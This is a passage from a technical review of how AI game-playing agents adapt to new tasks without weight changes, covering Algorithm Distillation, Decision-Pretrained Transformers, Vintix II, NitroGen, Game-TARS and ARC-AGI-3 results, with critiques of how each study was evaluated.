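Every possible situation would have to match a demonstrated one almost exactly. Even if the largest distance is 0.01, a very close match, the second term is 952 points, although the expert can earn at most 100. Longer episodes need even closer matches.

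The bound also doesn't depend on the transformer's weights, so it can't explain why pretraining helps. It does reflect the sensible idea that more demonstrations leave fewer situations far from a recorded one. Measured scores mostly improve with more demonstrations. In hand insertion, for example, REGENT rises from 62% with 25 demonstrations to 82% with 100.

### Hundreds of demonstrations for general-purpose models

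If Gato's only problem had been its short context window, models with very long windows should do much better. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with eight general-purpose models from late 2024, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received up to 512 expert episodes and up to a million tokens of context. The prompt didn't explain the rules or show any rewards. Every test episode began from a different starting position from any in the demonstrations, so replaying a demonstration wouldn't normally be enough.

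| Task | Effect of more demonstrations | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, an Atari game | One helped slightly, more did not | Below random play |
| Chess against a very weak program | Little effect | Lost most games |
| Crosswords | Mostly none | Nearly all solved |
| Simulated running cheetah | One or two helped, more hurt | About half the expert's score |
| Grid navigation | Gemini models improved steadily in some formats | Near expert |
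| Tic-tac-toe | o1-mini and o1-preview improved | Expert level |

In tic-tac-toe, o1-mini and o1-preview needed 256 demonstrations to reach expert level, which is good evidence of learning across a very long context. The crossword scores provide little evidence of adaptation, because the best models already had the necessary knowledge in their weights and solved the puzzles about equally well regardless of the number of demonstrations. These models were also already familiar with chess and tic-tac-toe, so a high score in this benchmark is weaker evidence of adaptation than a score that rises as demonstrations are added.

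In Phoenix, the models tended to repeat the same action. Holding down the fire button produces only one shot, so they fired less often than a random player. Context length still limited the tests, even with windows up to a thousand times the size of Gato's. Ruoss and colleagues could test only 100 steps, about six seconds of play, and only one demonstration of that length fit in the context windows of GPT-4o and o1.

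The cheetah results are harder to explain by a lack of space. The models did best with one or two demonstrations and got worse with more, although most still produced valid actions. Ruoss and colleagues call this "in-context interference" and do not identify its cause.

In a control experiment, the test episode was identical to the one demonstration in the prompt, so the model only had to copy the recorded actions. All the models tested this way except o1-mini did well on every task. This rules out the simplest explanation for the poor results, that the models couldn't read the observations or find the matching action. Because the control used only one demonstration, it doesn't show whether they could find the right example among hundreds.

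All of these models are now two years old, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The developers also hadn't trained these models specifically to imitate game demonstrations. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that such training could help a great deal, which fits what Raparthy and colleagues found with much smaller networks.

### Telling adaptation from copying

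Copying an expert is often the right thing to do, as when a robot completes its task by repeating a demonstrated movement. But an agent that can only copy will fail in situations the demonstrations don't cover, and a score alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent can do more than copy.

Raparthy and colleagues measured copying directly. Whenever their agent reached a situation that also occurred in the demonstration, they checked whether it took the same action as the expert. Comparing this in-context action accuracy with the score separates four cases in MiniHack:

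| Matches the demonstration | Score | Example | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | High | Labyrinth | The agent follows the demonstrated route |
| Rarely | High | Large mazes | The agent relies on skills from training |
| Often | Low | A corridor with four exits, three of them wrong | One mistake ruins the episode |
| Rarely | Low | Crossing streams of lava | Neither the demonstration nor the training helps |

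The agent's success in the large mazes may not show in-context adaptation. It did well after receiving a demonstration, but it had trained on a smaller maze and mostly ignored the demonstrated actions, so it might have done about as well without them. Testing the agent with no demonstration would provide a control.

High accuracy and a high score can still leave it unclear what the agent learned from a demonstration. Raparthy and colleagues classify the labyrinth result as in-context learning, and the demonstration did improve the agent's play, but the agent may have learned only the way through that labyrinth. Giving it a demonstration from a different labyrinth would show whether it had also learned something about the task as a whole, such as what the goal looks like.

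Both teams used sticky actions because randomness during the test makes pure copying harder. But the Atari games in REGENT's test repeated an action only 5% of the time, and the copying program still reached 82% in Ms. Pac-Man. With so little randomness, a game that is new to the agent can stay close enough to the recordings that copying nearly solves it.

The best available baseline is a copying program that uses the same demonstrations and the same measure of similarity as the agent. REGENT beats this baseline by a real but modest margin. Part of its lead may come from averaging over several examples, which requires no knowledge of other games, so a stricter baseline would take a vote among all 19 neighbours. Researchers could also split scores by distance to the nearest demonstration. A copying program should get worse as that distance grows, while an agent that has learned how a game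 works should still choose well on screens unlike any it was shown.

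## Adapting from trial and error without changing the weights

A demonstration requires someone who can already play the new game. Without a demonstration, an agent has to try actions, see which bring reward, and change how it plays. A network with frozen weights can do this if its input includes a record of its past actions and their results.

### A slot machine example

Suppose there are two slot machines, A and B. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The agent plays A and wins nothing. That result has a probability of 20% if A is the better machine and 80% if B is, so the probability that A is better falls from 50% to

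$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.2}{0.5 \cdot 0.2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.8} = 20\%$$

If the agent then plays B and wins, the probability that B is better rises from 80% to 94%.

A network can make this calculation with fixed weights. It reads the list "A, nothing; B, win" and outputs a probability of playing each machine next. Training determines the rule that turns lists into choices, so a new list can produce a new choice. The list has to include the rewards, because "A, B" alone doesn't show which machine is better. A demonstration can omit them, since an expert's choices already show which actions are good.

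The agent also has to explore by sometimes trying an action that doesn't currently look best. Researchers have found three main ways to train a network to do all this.

### Algorithm Distillation: copying a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded reinforcement learning agents throughout their training, from random moves to competent play. They then trained a transformer to predict every action in these learning histories:

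$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ contains all the observations, actions and rewards in history $n$ before step $t$, across many episodes. This is behaviour cloning of an agent that is still learning. A recorded learner might begin by playing both slot machines equally often and end up playing the better one 95% of the time. To predict the learner's later choices, the network has to use the earlier wins and losses. When the network acts for itself, it adds its own actions and their results to the sequence and improves as the recorded learners did.

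Algorithm Distillation needs complete, ordered learning histories in which the agent's play improves. The context window also has to cover several episodes, because a learner's play barely changes over a short stretch, and the network could predict it well by copying that level of skill without learning to improve.

Another advantage of training on real learning histories is that the network has no reason to treat its own choices as evidence, a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. The recorded learner didn't know which machine was better, so its choices carry no information beyond the results that led to them.

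### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer: predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to answer a more direct question: given some experience of a task, what is the best action in this situation? The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \log P_\theta\!\left(a^\star \mid o_q,\, D_j\right)\right]$$

where $D_j$ is a set of $j$ recorded steps from the task, $o_q$ is the situation in question and $a^\star$ is the best action there. With unlimited data, the network that minimises this loss outputs

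$$P_\theta(a \mid o_q, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\; \pi^\star_\tau(a \mid o_q)$$

where $\tau$ ranges over the possible tasks and $\pi^\star_\tau$ is the best policy for each. Sampling an action from this distribution is equivalent to guessing which task it is, with the right probabilities, and playing the best action for that guess. This is posterior sampling. After losing on machine A, the agent plays B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, so it keeps exploring for as long as it is uncertain.

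The method is more complicated in tasks with many steps. Ordinary posterior sampling keeps one guess for a whole episode, while an agent that samples again at every step can start walking towards one possible goal and then turn back towards another.

The data requirements are almost the reverse of those for Algorithm Distillation. The recorded steps can come in any order and from players of any skill, and the training program shuffles them. But someone has to supply the best action for every situation in question, which requires an expert for each training task. Shuffling also discards the order of recent events, which an agent needs in games like Breakout to tell which way the ball is moving.

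### Online meta-training: rewarding the agent for learning

A third approach trains the agent by letting it play. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) called their version RL-squared, because one reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network to behave like another. The agent plays several episodes of the same task and keeps its memory between them. Training maximises the total return over all these episodes:

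$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\right]$$

where $R_k$ is the return of episode $k$ in task $\tau$. A poor first episode can be worthwhile if the agent discovers something that improves the rest, so exploration earns reward directly. The cost is that the agent needs a simulator for every training task and a very large amount of play.

DeepMind's AdA (2023) is the best-known large example of this. It trained in a 3D world whose generator varies the layout, the goals and the rules for what happens when objects touch. On hand-designed held-out tasks, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players did. These tasks had new goals and rules, but the agent's body, controls and screen format stayed the same.

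AMAGO-2 (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) uses classification losses to keep tasks with large returns from dominating training, much as Scaled Q-learning did in Atari.

| Method | What training needs | Where exploration comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | Ordered histories of improving play | The recorded learners' exploration |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Experience of any quality, plus expert actions | Uncertainty about the task |
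| Online meta-training | Simulators and a great deal of play | Higher returns in later episodes |

Only the first two methods can learn from recordings alone, so they fit best with the generalist agents discussed so far.

### Vintix: improving play made from noise

*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) extended Algorithm Distillation from small grid worlds to 87 simulated control tasks. These are 45 Meta-World tasks, 11 MuJoCo robots, 15 tasks for a pair of robot hands (Bi-DexHands) and 16 versions of an industrial control problem (Industrial Benchmark). The model has 332 million parameters. Each step takes one of the 8,192 entries in its context window, which is enough for 81 Meta-World episodes.

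Recording complete learning histories for so many tasks would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers imitated them. They took a trained demonstrator and mixed its actions with random noise:

$$a = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_D(s) + \epsilon\, u$$

where $\pi_D(s)$ is the demonstrator's action, $u$ is a random action, and $\epsilon$ falls from 1 to 0 over the history. If the demonstrator would set a motor to 0.6 and the random value is −0.2, then $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives 0.2. For some tasks the researchers adjusted how quickly the noise fades, so that scores would rise smoothly.

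The resulting scores look like those of a learner, but the demonstrator knows the task from the start and improves on schedule, whatever rewards it receives. This brings back the risk of self-delusion. In a version with two slot machines, suppose the recorded player chooses at random 20% of the time and otherwise picks the better machine, so it picks the better machine 90% of the time overall. Seeing it choose A multiplies the odds that A is better by nine, while a loss on A only divides them by four. A model that reads its own choices as if the recorded player had made them would therefore raise its probability that A is better from 50% to 69% after choosing A and losing.

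The schedule also makes rising scores harder to interpret. In the training data, play always improves as the history gets longer, so a model could improve over time just by reproducing the fading noise. Polubarov and colleagues compared Vintix with two other versions on training tasks. The version trained without rewards learned more slowly on Meta-World and ended with lower scores, so rewards do contribute. The version trained only on expert play levelled off at about 80% of the demonstrator's score, compared with 97% for Vintix on MuJoCo and 95% on Meta-World.

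Vintix still performed nearly as well as the demonstrators on variants of known tasks. In MuJoCo, it needed more episodes when gravity changed by 10% or the surroundings were more viscous. Its final performance was slightly lower on new settings of the industrial problem.

Entirely new tasks were much harder. The researchers highlight one better and one worse result in each of two domains:

| New task | Score, starting with an empty context |
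|---|---|
| Door unlocking (Meta-World) | 47% of the demonstrator's |
| Opening a door inward (Bi-DexHands) | 31% |
| Bin picking (Meta-World) | Same as random play |
| Handling a kettle (Bi-DexHands) | Below random play |

The 31% stayed constant over the test, so even that better result didn't come from learning by trial and error. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that Vintix can't yet handle significantly new tasks, and point out that earlier studies used far more training tasks, even in toy worlds.

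### Vintix II: more tasks and a different objective

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues published the successor, *Vintix II*, in April 2026. They switched to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and trained a model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks in 10 domains. The new domains include driving, heating and cooling buildings, and moving a simulated humanoid. The recordings contain 710 million steps, 3.2 times as many as before. They held out 46 tasks.

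The researchers still recorded noisy demonstrators, but shuffled the steps and always trained the model to predict the demonstrator's noise-free action. The fading noise therefore can't produce a rising score by itself, as it could in Vintix. The risk of self-delusion remains because the actions in the training contexts still partly reflect the demonstrator's knowledge of the task. Using purely random actions would remove this clue, but the researchers don't report testing that.

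Posterior sampling requires a network that can represent several different good actions and pick one. Gato's bins allow this, but Vintix was trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the good actions. Vintix II instead uses flow matching, a method from image generation. It starts from a random action $x_0$ and learns a velocity that carries it to the expert action $a^\star$:

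$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left\| v_\eta(h, x_t, t) - (a^\star - x_0) \right\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^\star$$

Here $h$ is the transformer's summary of the situation and context, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. If $x_0 = -0.5$ and $a^\star = 0.7$, the halfway point is 0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.2. To act, the program draws a new random start and follows the learned velocity in 32 small steps. Different starts can lead to different actions, so the same network can steer left one time and right another.

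Polubarov and colleagues tested the model in two ways. In a prompted run, the context is a fixed record of 2,500 steps from a demonstrator playing the new task. In a cold start, the context begins empty and fills with the agent's own steps and rewards, so this is the real test of trial and error.

With a prompt, Vintix II reached 102% of the demonstrator's score on held-out driving tasks, 100% on ControlGym (a collection of control problems), and 92% and 78% on two building-energy domains. It scored 63 points higher than a prompted Vintix on new Meta-World tasks and 17 points higher on Bi-DexHands. It also beat REGENT by 8.2% on the Meta-World tasks, though REGENT was tested with goals that moved between episodes.

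These gains don't show that the Decision-Pretrained Transformer is better than Algorithm Distillation. Vintix II also has almost three times as many parameters, more data and a different output method, and no experiment changes only the objective.

### When equal scores mean adaptation

A cold start did about as well as a prompted run in eight of the 10 domains and worse in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands. This could mean that the agent works out a new task for itself in most domains. However, the two scores would also match if one fixed policy suited every variant, or if the agent failed both ways. The appendix gives the score for each task and describes how the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks:

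| Domain and number of held-out tasks | What is new | Cold start | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (11 known robots) | Gravity or viscosity | 80–100% | 60–100% |
| MetaDrive (4) | Road layout | 90–100% | 70–110% |
| CityLearn (4) | Months of the year, same buildings | 80% in all | 80% in all |
| Industrial Benchmark (5) | Settings of 80–100 instead of 0–75 | 100% in all | 80–100% |
| SinerGym (11) | Weather, same building types | −10% to 120% | 70–120% |
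| ControlGym (3) | System to control | 100%, 100%, −450% | 100% in all |
| Kinetix (6) | 2D physics puzzle | One at 100%, the rest 0–40% | One at 100%, the rest −10% to 40% |
| HumEnv (3) | Pose or movement of a humanoid | 0–20% | 0–20% |
| Meta-World (5) | Manipulation task | 0%, 0%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 0%, 0%, 90%, 100%, 100% |
| Bi-DexHands (5) | Two-handed task | −130% to 30% | −120% to 30% |

The MuJoCo variants aren't among the 46 held-out tasks, which add up to that number without them.

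One fixed policy is enough to explain Vintix II's driving results. The demonstrators are three programs, one for maps with roundabouts, one for maps without them, and one for maps with obstacles. The second succeeds 98% of the time across many road layouts without learning anything about each one, and Vintix II can do the same by copying it. From its first episode on the training maps, Vintix II drives about as well as the demonstrator.

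MuJoCo is similar. Most of its robots have their own format of observations and actions, so the agent hardly needs the context to know which robot it controls. MuJoCo's reference scores also seem to come from demonstrators trained under normal physics. On the inverted pendulum task, the demonstrator scores 1,000 under normal physics but averages 222 under altered physics. A score of 100% may therefore mean only that Vintix II matches a policy that hasn't adapted either.

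The clearest sign of a model failing to adapt comes from CityLearn, where the task is to manage the energy of five houses for a month. Vintix II matches the demonstrator in all 20 training months but scores 80% in the four held-out ones, with or without a prompt. The prompt covers more than three full runs of the month, and changing its size makes no difference. A model that used its context well should close at least some of that gap.

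In HumEnv and most of Kinetix, the scores match because the agent fails either way. It also scores 50% or less on eight of the 12 HumEnv training tasks, so it has few humanoid skills to apply to a new movement. The one Kinetix puzzle it solves involves moving an arm, as do three of the training puzzles.

Context does matter in the remaining domains. In SinerGym, where the agent heats and cools buildings, a prompt raises the score on one September task from −10% to 70% and on one winter task from 40% to 90%. In ControlGym, the agent scores very poorly from a cold start on a simulated quantum system but perfectly with a prompt. Polubarov and colleagues count a cold start as equal to a prompted run in both domains, so the domain averages hide individual tasks where the agent can't work out what to do without a prompt.

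Industrial Benchmark is the most likely case of successful trial and error. Larger prompts improve the score, so the model is using its context, and from a cold start the agent matches the demonstrator in all five new settings. But these settings are close to the training ones, and it is unclear how much the agent improved during the test, because the researchers plot the score after each episode only for training tasks. Curves for the held-out tasks would show whether the agent started lower and learned, or performed well from the start.

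Even those curves would not show learning within the first episode, which can last hundreds of steps. A stronger test would be to put experience from a different variant in the context. If the score stays the same, the agent isn't using the context to tell the variants apart.

To see how context changes the model's actions, Polubarov and colleagues drew 100 actions for the same situation with prompts of increasing size, from nothing to 500 demonstrator steps. The actions varied widely at first and became concentrated as the prompt grew, as posterior sampling predicts. But a model that imitates the prompt would also become more certain, and a model that has mistaken the task can still be certain of the wrong action.

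### Why cold starts fail

Exploration is a serious weakness of Vintix II, as its results on Meta-World's 45 training tasks show. With a prompt, it matches the demonstrator in all of them, but from a cold start it scores 20% or less in nine, including pushing a coffee cup and inserting a peg. It has the skills for these nine tasks but, without a prompt, doesn't discover that it should use them.

Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that the model's exploration is limited. Posterior sampling only selects actions that would be best in some task that is plausible under the model, so it depends on good estimates of which tasks are plausible. The model learned these estimates from contexts in which a partly expert player had already reached the important objects. An agent that starts alone may spend many episodes without touching the cup, and its training included few such contexts. Self-delusion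 could make this worse by strengthening an early wrong guess.

Some researchers argue that adapting to new Meta-World tasks from a cold start is unrealistic without further information about the goal. The agent's scores only partly fit that view. With prompts, it solves door locking, door unlocking and hand insertion, but it stays at 0% on bin picking and box closing even with 25 demonstrations. In Bi-DexHands, the prompt mainly raises the agent's score on the kettle task from far below random play to about random, so the advantage over a cold start there isn't evidence of useful learning.

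Vintix II also cannot run on a task with a new observation or action format, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each group of tasks that share a format. It receives a label for the group but not for the task, so it must use the context to distinguish tasks within a group. One of the five held-out Bi-DexHands tasks, passing an object from hand to hand, has a new format, so the researchers gave it a score of zero without running it. Every other held-out task shares its format with at least one training task. In the terms of the first section, the tests therefore cover new levels, modes and goals, but not new bodies or suites.

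The model also has little data for its size, with 0.76 recorded steps per parameter. Polubarov and colleagues compare this with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common recommendation for language models. The comparison is rough because a step contains many numbers, while a token is only a piece of a word. Still, 209 is a small number of tasks for learning a general way to explore, and many of them differ only in the weather, the month or a single setting.

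### World models that learn new rules

An agent could also use its experience to learn how a new environment works, and then plan. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a world model can learn a new environment this way with frozen weights. The model's context contains up to 256 records, each with a screen, an action and the next screen. The model uses these records to predict what a given action will do on another screen.

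The main tests use a grid with obstacles, where hidden rules change how the agent moves. One rule turns every command by 90 degrees, so "up" moves the agent right. Another adds a wind that pushes the agent south. The researchers trained models on nine rules, one at a time, and tested them on ten pairs of rules that act together. With no context, the models predicted the agent's next position correctly 31.6% of the time. With 256 records of random moves in context, accuracy rose to 69.3%.

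Yan and colleagues also changed the context to see what the model was using, which is the kind of test that Vintix II lacks. They ran these tests separately on the same sort of rule pairs and measured how often a planner using the model reached its goal:

| Context | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
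| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Right rules, but each action paired with another record's screens | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The model predicts just as well when the context comes from another map, so it isn't memorising the map. It predicts worse with context from the wrong rules than with no context, which shows that it relies on what the actions did. A single fixed prediction rule couldn't produce this pattern.

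The model also does more than copy. In a related test with 13 single rules missing from training, it was more accurate on every rule than a program that finds the most similar record in the context and reuses its outcome. For the 90-degree turn, the model scored 98.9% and the copying program 71.2%.

But better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. Models trained with more computation gained more prediction accuracy from the same context, but the context's benefit for reaching goals peaked at 46 percentage points and then fell to 27. During long training runs, the error on new rule pairs often rose while the error on familiar rules kept falling. These models all have fewer than a million parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

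This is also an easier problem than learning a new game. The context comes from random moves, which quickly reveal how a small grid works but would rarely get past the start of a long game. The context contains no rewards because the planner receives a picture of the goal. In a new Atari game, an agent would have to discover what earns points as well as how things move.

On one of the 13 missing rules, average accuracy rose even though the model failed to learn the rule. In this rule, a gate blocks horizontal movement in every second row. The training rules included three similar gates, such as one that blocks the other rows. With 256 records, overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 87.3%. But on the 507 test moves that the gate should have blocked, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, because the model predicted that the agent would pass straight through. Those moves make up about an eighth of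 the test, so accuracy on the others must have been above 99%. The context evidently led the model to predict ordinary movement, which fit most of the records but ignored the gate.

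## Playing unfamiliar games with models trained on web and video data

Gato, JOWA and Vintix II all learned from recordings of other agents, so someone first had to train or program a good player for every task. People have posted far more recorded gameplay online, but an ordinary gameplay video shows only the screen, and behaviour cloning also requires a record of the buttons the player pressed.

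Since 2025, researchers have tried two new approaches. One recovers button presses from the minority of videos that display them. The other starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on text and images from the web, and trains it to operate a game's controls.

Both use the same action format for every game. Thousands of commercial games accept the same gamepad or the same keyboard and mouse, so a network that outputs button presses can run in a new game without the new layers that Vintix II would need. It still has to learn what each button does in that game.

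### Reading button presses from videos

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, used videos in which the player shows a small picture of a gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. Speedrunners started this practice and many other players have adopted it. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such videos from 818 creators and extracted the actions in three steps:

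1. A program finds the gamepad by comparing 25 frames of each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers.
2. A network reads the cropped gamepad, two frames at a time. It outputs which buttons are down and where each joystick is on an 11-by-11 grid. The researchers trained it on 8 million artificial frames, made by drawing gamepads in random states over game footage, so they knew the right answers.
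3. A filter keeps only stretches where the player presses something in at least half of the time steps. Without it, the agent predicted "do nothing" too often.

This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The researchers also covered the on-screen gamepad in the training images so that the agent couldn't learn to read the player's inputs from it.

In test recordings with known inputs, the network got 96% of button states right, and its joystick readings explained 84% of the variation in the true positions. The recordings contain other errors, since the displayed gamepad lags slightly behind the game and some players reassign their buttons. Unlike Gato's recordings, these also include weak play, because the filter checks how active players are, not how well they play.

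The hours are spread unevenly across games. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours each and together make up over a third of the data, while 233 games have less than an hour each. Action role-playing games account for 35% of the hours.

The agent, NitroGen, has 500 million parameters. An image network turns one 256×256-pixel frame into 256 tokens, and a transformer uses them to produce the next 16 actions at once, with the same flow-matching method as Vintix II. Each action consists of 16 on/off button values and four numbers for the two joysticks. NitroGen uses no rewards or instructions, so its training is plain behaviour cloning.

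Magne and colleagues found that adding earlier frames didn't help, so NitroGen takes only the current frame as input. It therefore has no record of its earlier attempts and can't adapt in context. Improving it at a new game requires changing its weights.

### What NitroGen's 52% measures

The test suite has 30 tasks from ten commercial games, such as winning a boss fight or reaching a certain place. A program controls the game's clock and freezes the action while the network computes, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. Without fine-tuning, NitroGen completed between 38% and 62% of a task on average, depending on the type of game and task.

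Magne and colleagues trained this version on the whole dataset and did not hold out the test games. Some of these games generate new levels every time, and NitroGen did about as well in them as in games with fixed layouts, which is evidence that it generalises to new levels of known games. The researchers report no scores for random play or human players on these tasks, so it's hard to say how much skill a 50% completion rate requires.

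For new games, they removed one game from pretraining, fine-tuned on it, and compared the result with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data with the same amount of computation:

| Held-out game | Data from that game | Tasks | From scratch | Pretrained | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roguelike seen from above | 60 hours | All | 48.1% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Roguelike seen from above | 120 hours | All | 57.8% | 65.6% | 13% |
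| Roguelike seen from above | 240 hours | All | 76.0% | 81.0% | 7% |
| 3D action role-playing game | 30 hours | Combat | 48.3% | 73.3% | 52% |
| 3D action role-playing game | 30 hours | Navigation | 48.0% | 60.0% | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | 30 hours | Specific to the game | 63.3% | 66.6% | 5% |

The headline gain of up to 52% is the largest of these six results. One version of the abstract includes this figure but omits that it required fine-tuning, so it is easy to mistake for a zero-shot result. In the version for the CVPR conference in June 2026, Magne and colleagues explicitly attribute the gain to fine-tuned models.

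Pretraining seemed to help most when the new game resembled the training data, though only two games were held out. Action role-playing games are the most common type in the dataset, and many of them have similar fighting and movement. In the roguelike, pretraining helped less than adding more data from that game. With 60 hours of roguelike data, pretraining added 4.9 points, while another 60 hours of data added 9.7 points to the network trained from scratch.

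NitroGen also needs a lot of data to learn a new game. JOWA had less than six minutes from each of its held-out Atari games, while NitroGen needs dozens of hours of labelled play. Commercial games are far more complex than Atari games, but someone still has to obtain that data for each new one.

### Game-TARS: teaching a language model to use a keyboard and mouse

ByteDance's agent, described in *Game-TARS* (2025), starts from a vision-language model. Its basic actions are moving the mouse by a given distance, clicking a mouse button, and pressing one or more keys. It can also do nothing, or write out a thought before it acts. The smaller of its two main versions uses 2.5 billion of its language model's parameters at a time.

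Pretraining used more than 20,000 hours of play, and the full game data covers over 500 games. The researchers mixed this with about 200 billion tokens of general material, such as captions and questions about images, and with recordings of agents writing code and doing research on the web. For part of the game data, they asked players to think aloud as they played. A speech recogniser transcribed the comments and a language model cleaned them up, so the agent could learn from the players' reasons as well as their key presses.

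Human play creates a problem for next-action prediction. Players hold keys down, so more than 90% of recorded actions just repeat the previous one, and a network can predict most of them without looking at the screen. *Game-TARS* therefore gives repeated actions less weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \omega_t \log P(a_t \mid H_t), \qquad \omega_t = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k_t - 1}$$

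Here $H_t$ is the history and $k_t$ counts how many steps in a row the player has taken the same action. If a player holds W for four steps, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. This weighting lowered overall accuracy on recordings from 59% to 47% but raised accuracy on actions that didn't repeat the previous one from 12% to 39%. Success in Minecraft combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. Prediction accuracy was a poor measure of playing ability here, as it was for Gato.

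The next training stage prepares the agent for unfamiliar controls. In each recording, the program may, for example, replace the W key with X and state in the prompt that X moves forward. The agent then has to read the prompt to act correctly, because its habits from earlier games are wrong. The program also multiplies all mouse movements in a recording by a random factor. To predict the next movement, the agent has to see how far earlier ones turned the view. This trains a limited kind of in-context adaptation and addresses the problem that the same button can have different effects in different games.

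### Game-TARS and SIMA 2 in games outside their training

Game-TARS's training data included Minecraft, so its Minecraft tests use new tasks and starting positions in a familiar game. The smaller version of Game-TARS succeeded in 72% of tasks that involve exploring and handling objects, 55% of crafting tasks and 66% of combat tasks, compared with 42%, 37% and 32% for the best earlier agents.

Adding 200 billion tokens from other games to the Minecraft data raised success from 42% to 65%, and the general material and recordings from other fields raised it to 72%. Keyboard and mouse actions, the universal format, did worse with small datasets than a format designed around clicking on named screen elements, and were only an advantage with large datasets.

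The researchers tested Game-TARS on four browser games that were entirely new to it: a racing game, a jumping game, an endless runner and a flying game. The agent beat human newcomers at jumping and flying and came close to them in most of the rest. The comparison has some weaknesses, since it uses the best score from at least four people and the best of at least five runs by the agent, and two of the games lasted only 20 seconds. The prompt also gave Game-TARS the basic rules and controls, so it didn't have to discover them.

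Game-TARS also outscored GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of the four maps tested in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Those models had no comparable training in games and are now more than a year old. Game-TARS had trained on other shooting games, so VizDoom was about as new to it as Space Invaders is to an agent trained on Demon Attack. Testing the vision-language model that Game-TARS was built from on the same maps would show how much the game training added.

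The agents in DeepMind's SIMA project similarly read the screen, follow written instructions and use a keyboard and mouse. *Game-TARS* notes that DeepMind tested the first SIMA mainly on short tasks in a few games from its training. DeepMind also tested SIMA 2, which is built on its Gemini model, in held-out games such as ASKA, a survival game about Vikings. In SIMA 2's self-improvement experiments, Gemini sets tasks in a new world and scores the agent's attempts, and the agent then trains on that experience. This changes the weights, so any gain comes from fine-tuning, even though no person supplies demonstrations or rewards.

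### General-purpose models in games without instructions

The strongest recent evidence of adaptation with frozen weights comes from general-purpose language models. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, so having read about other games should help little. Human testers could solve every game, while the best AI systems in March scored below 1%.

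In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 attempts at its benchmark by two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly saw what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

The way the test stored each model's earlier work also lowered scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed the commercial game Pokémon FireRed but did poorly on these puzzles. OpenAI enabled one setting that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and another that condensed long histories to fit in the context window. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

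ARC Prize now reports scores for both setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The table combines September results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with December results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
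|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two setups use the same weights and games, so the gap within each row comes from what the model can keep of its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra improved from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. It should have had little hidden reasoning to keep, so the fuller game history probably explains much of the gain.

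GPT-6 Astra writes its notes on the game's rules in a compact code it invented. In one game, it listed the length of each moving part and the order in which to extend and shorten them. With a provider adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize based the human figures on about 500 members of the public, counting only those who finished each level. The human players had no scratch pad, which gave the model some advantage. The action count measures how much experience of a game the player needed, which is what matters for adaptation, but it leaves out the time and computation spent between actions.

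Other setups give the model tools. In one of ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra could run its own programs, and in a maze with guards it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights and predict patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. NVIDIA (2026) reports that an agent system built around Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the benchmark's public games, compared with 30% for the model alone. Such results reflect both the model and the software it used.

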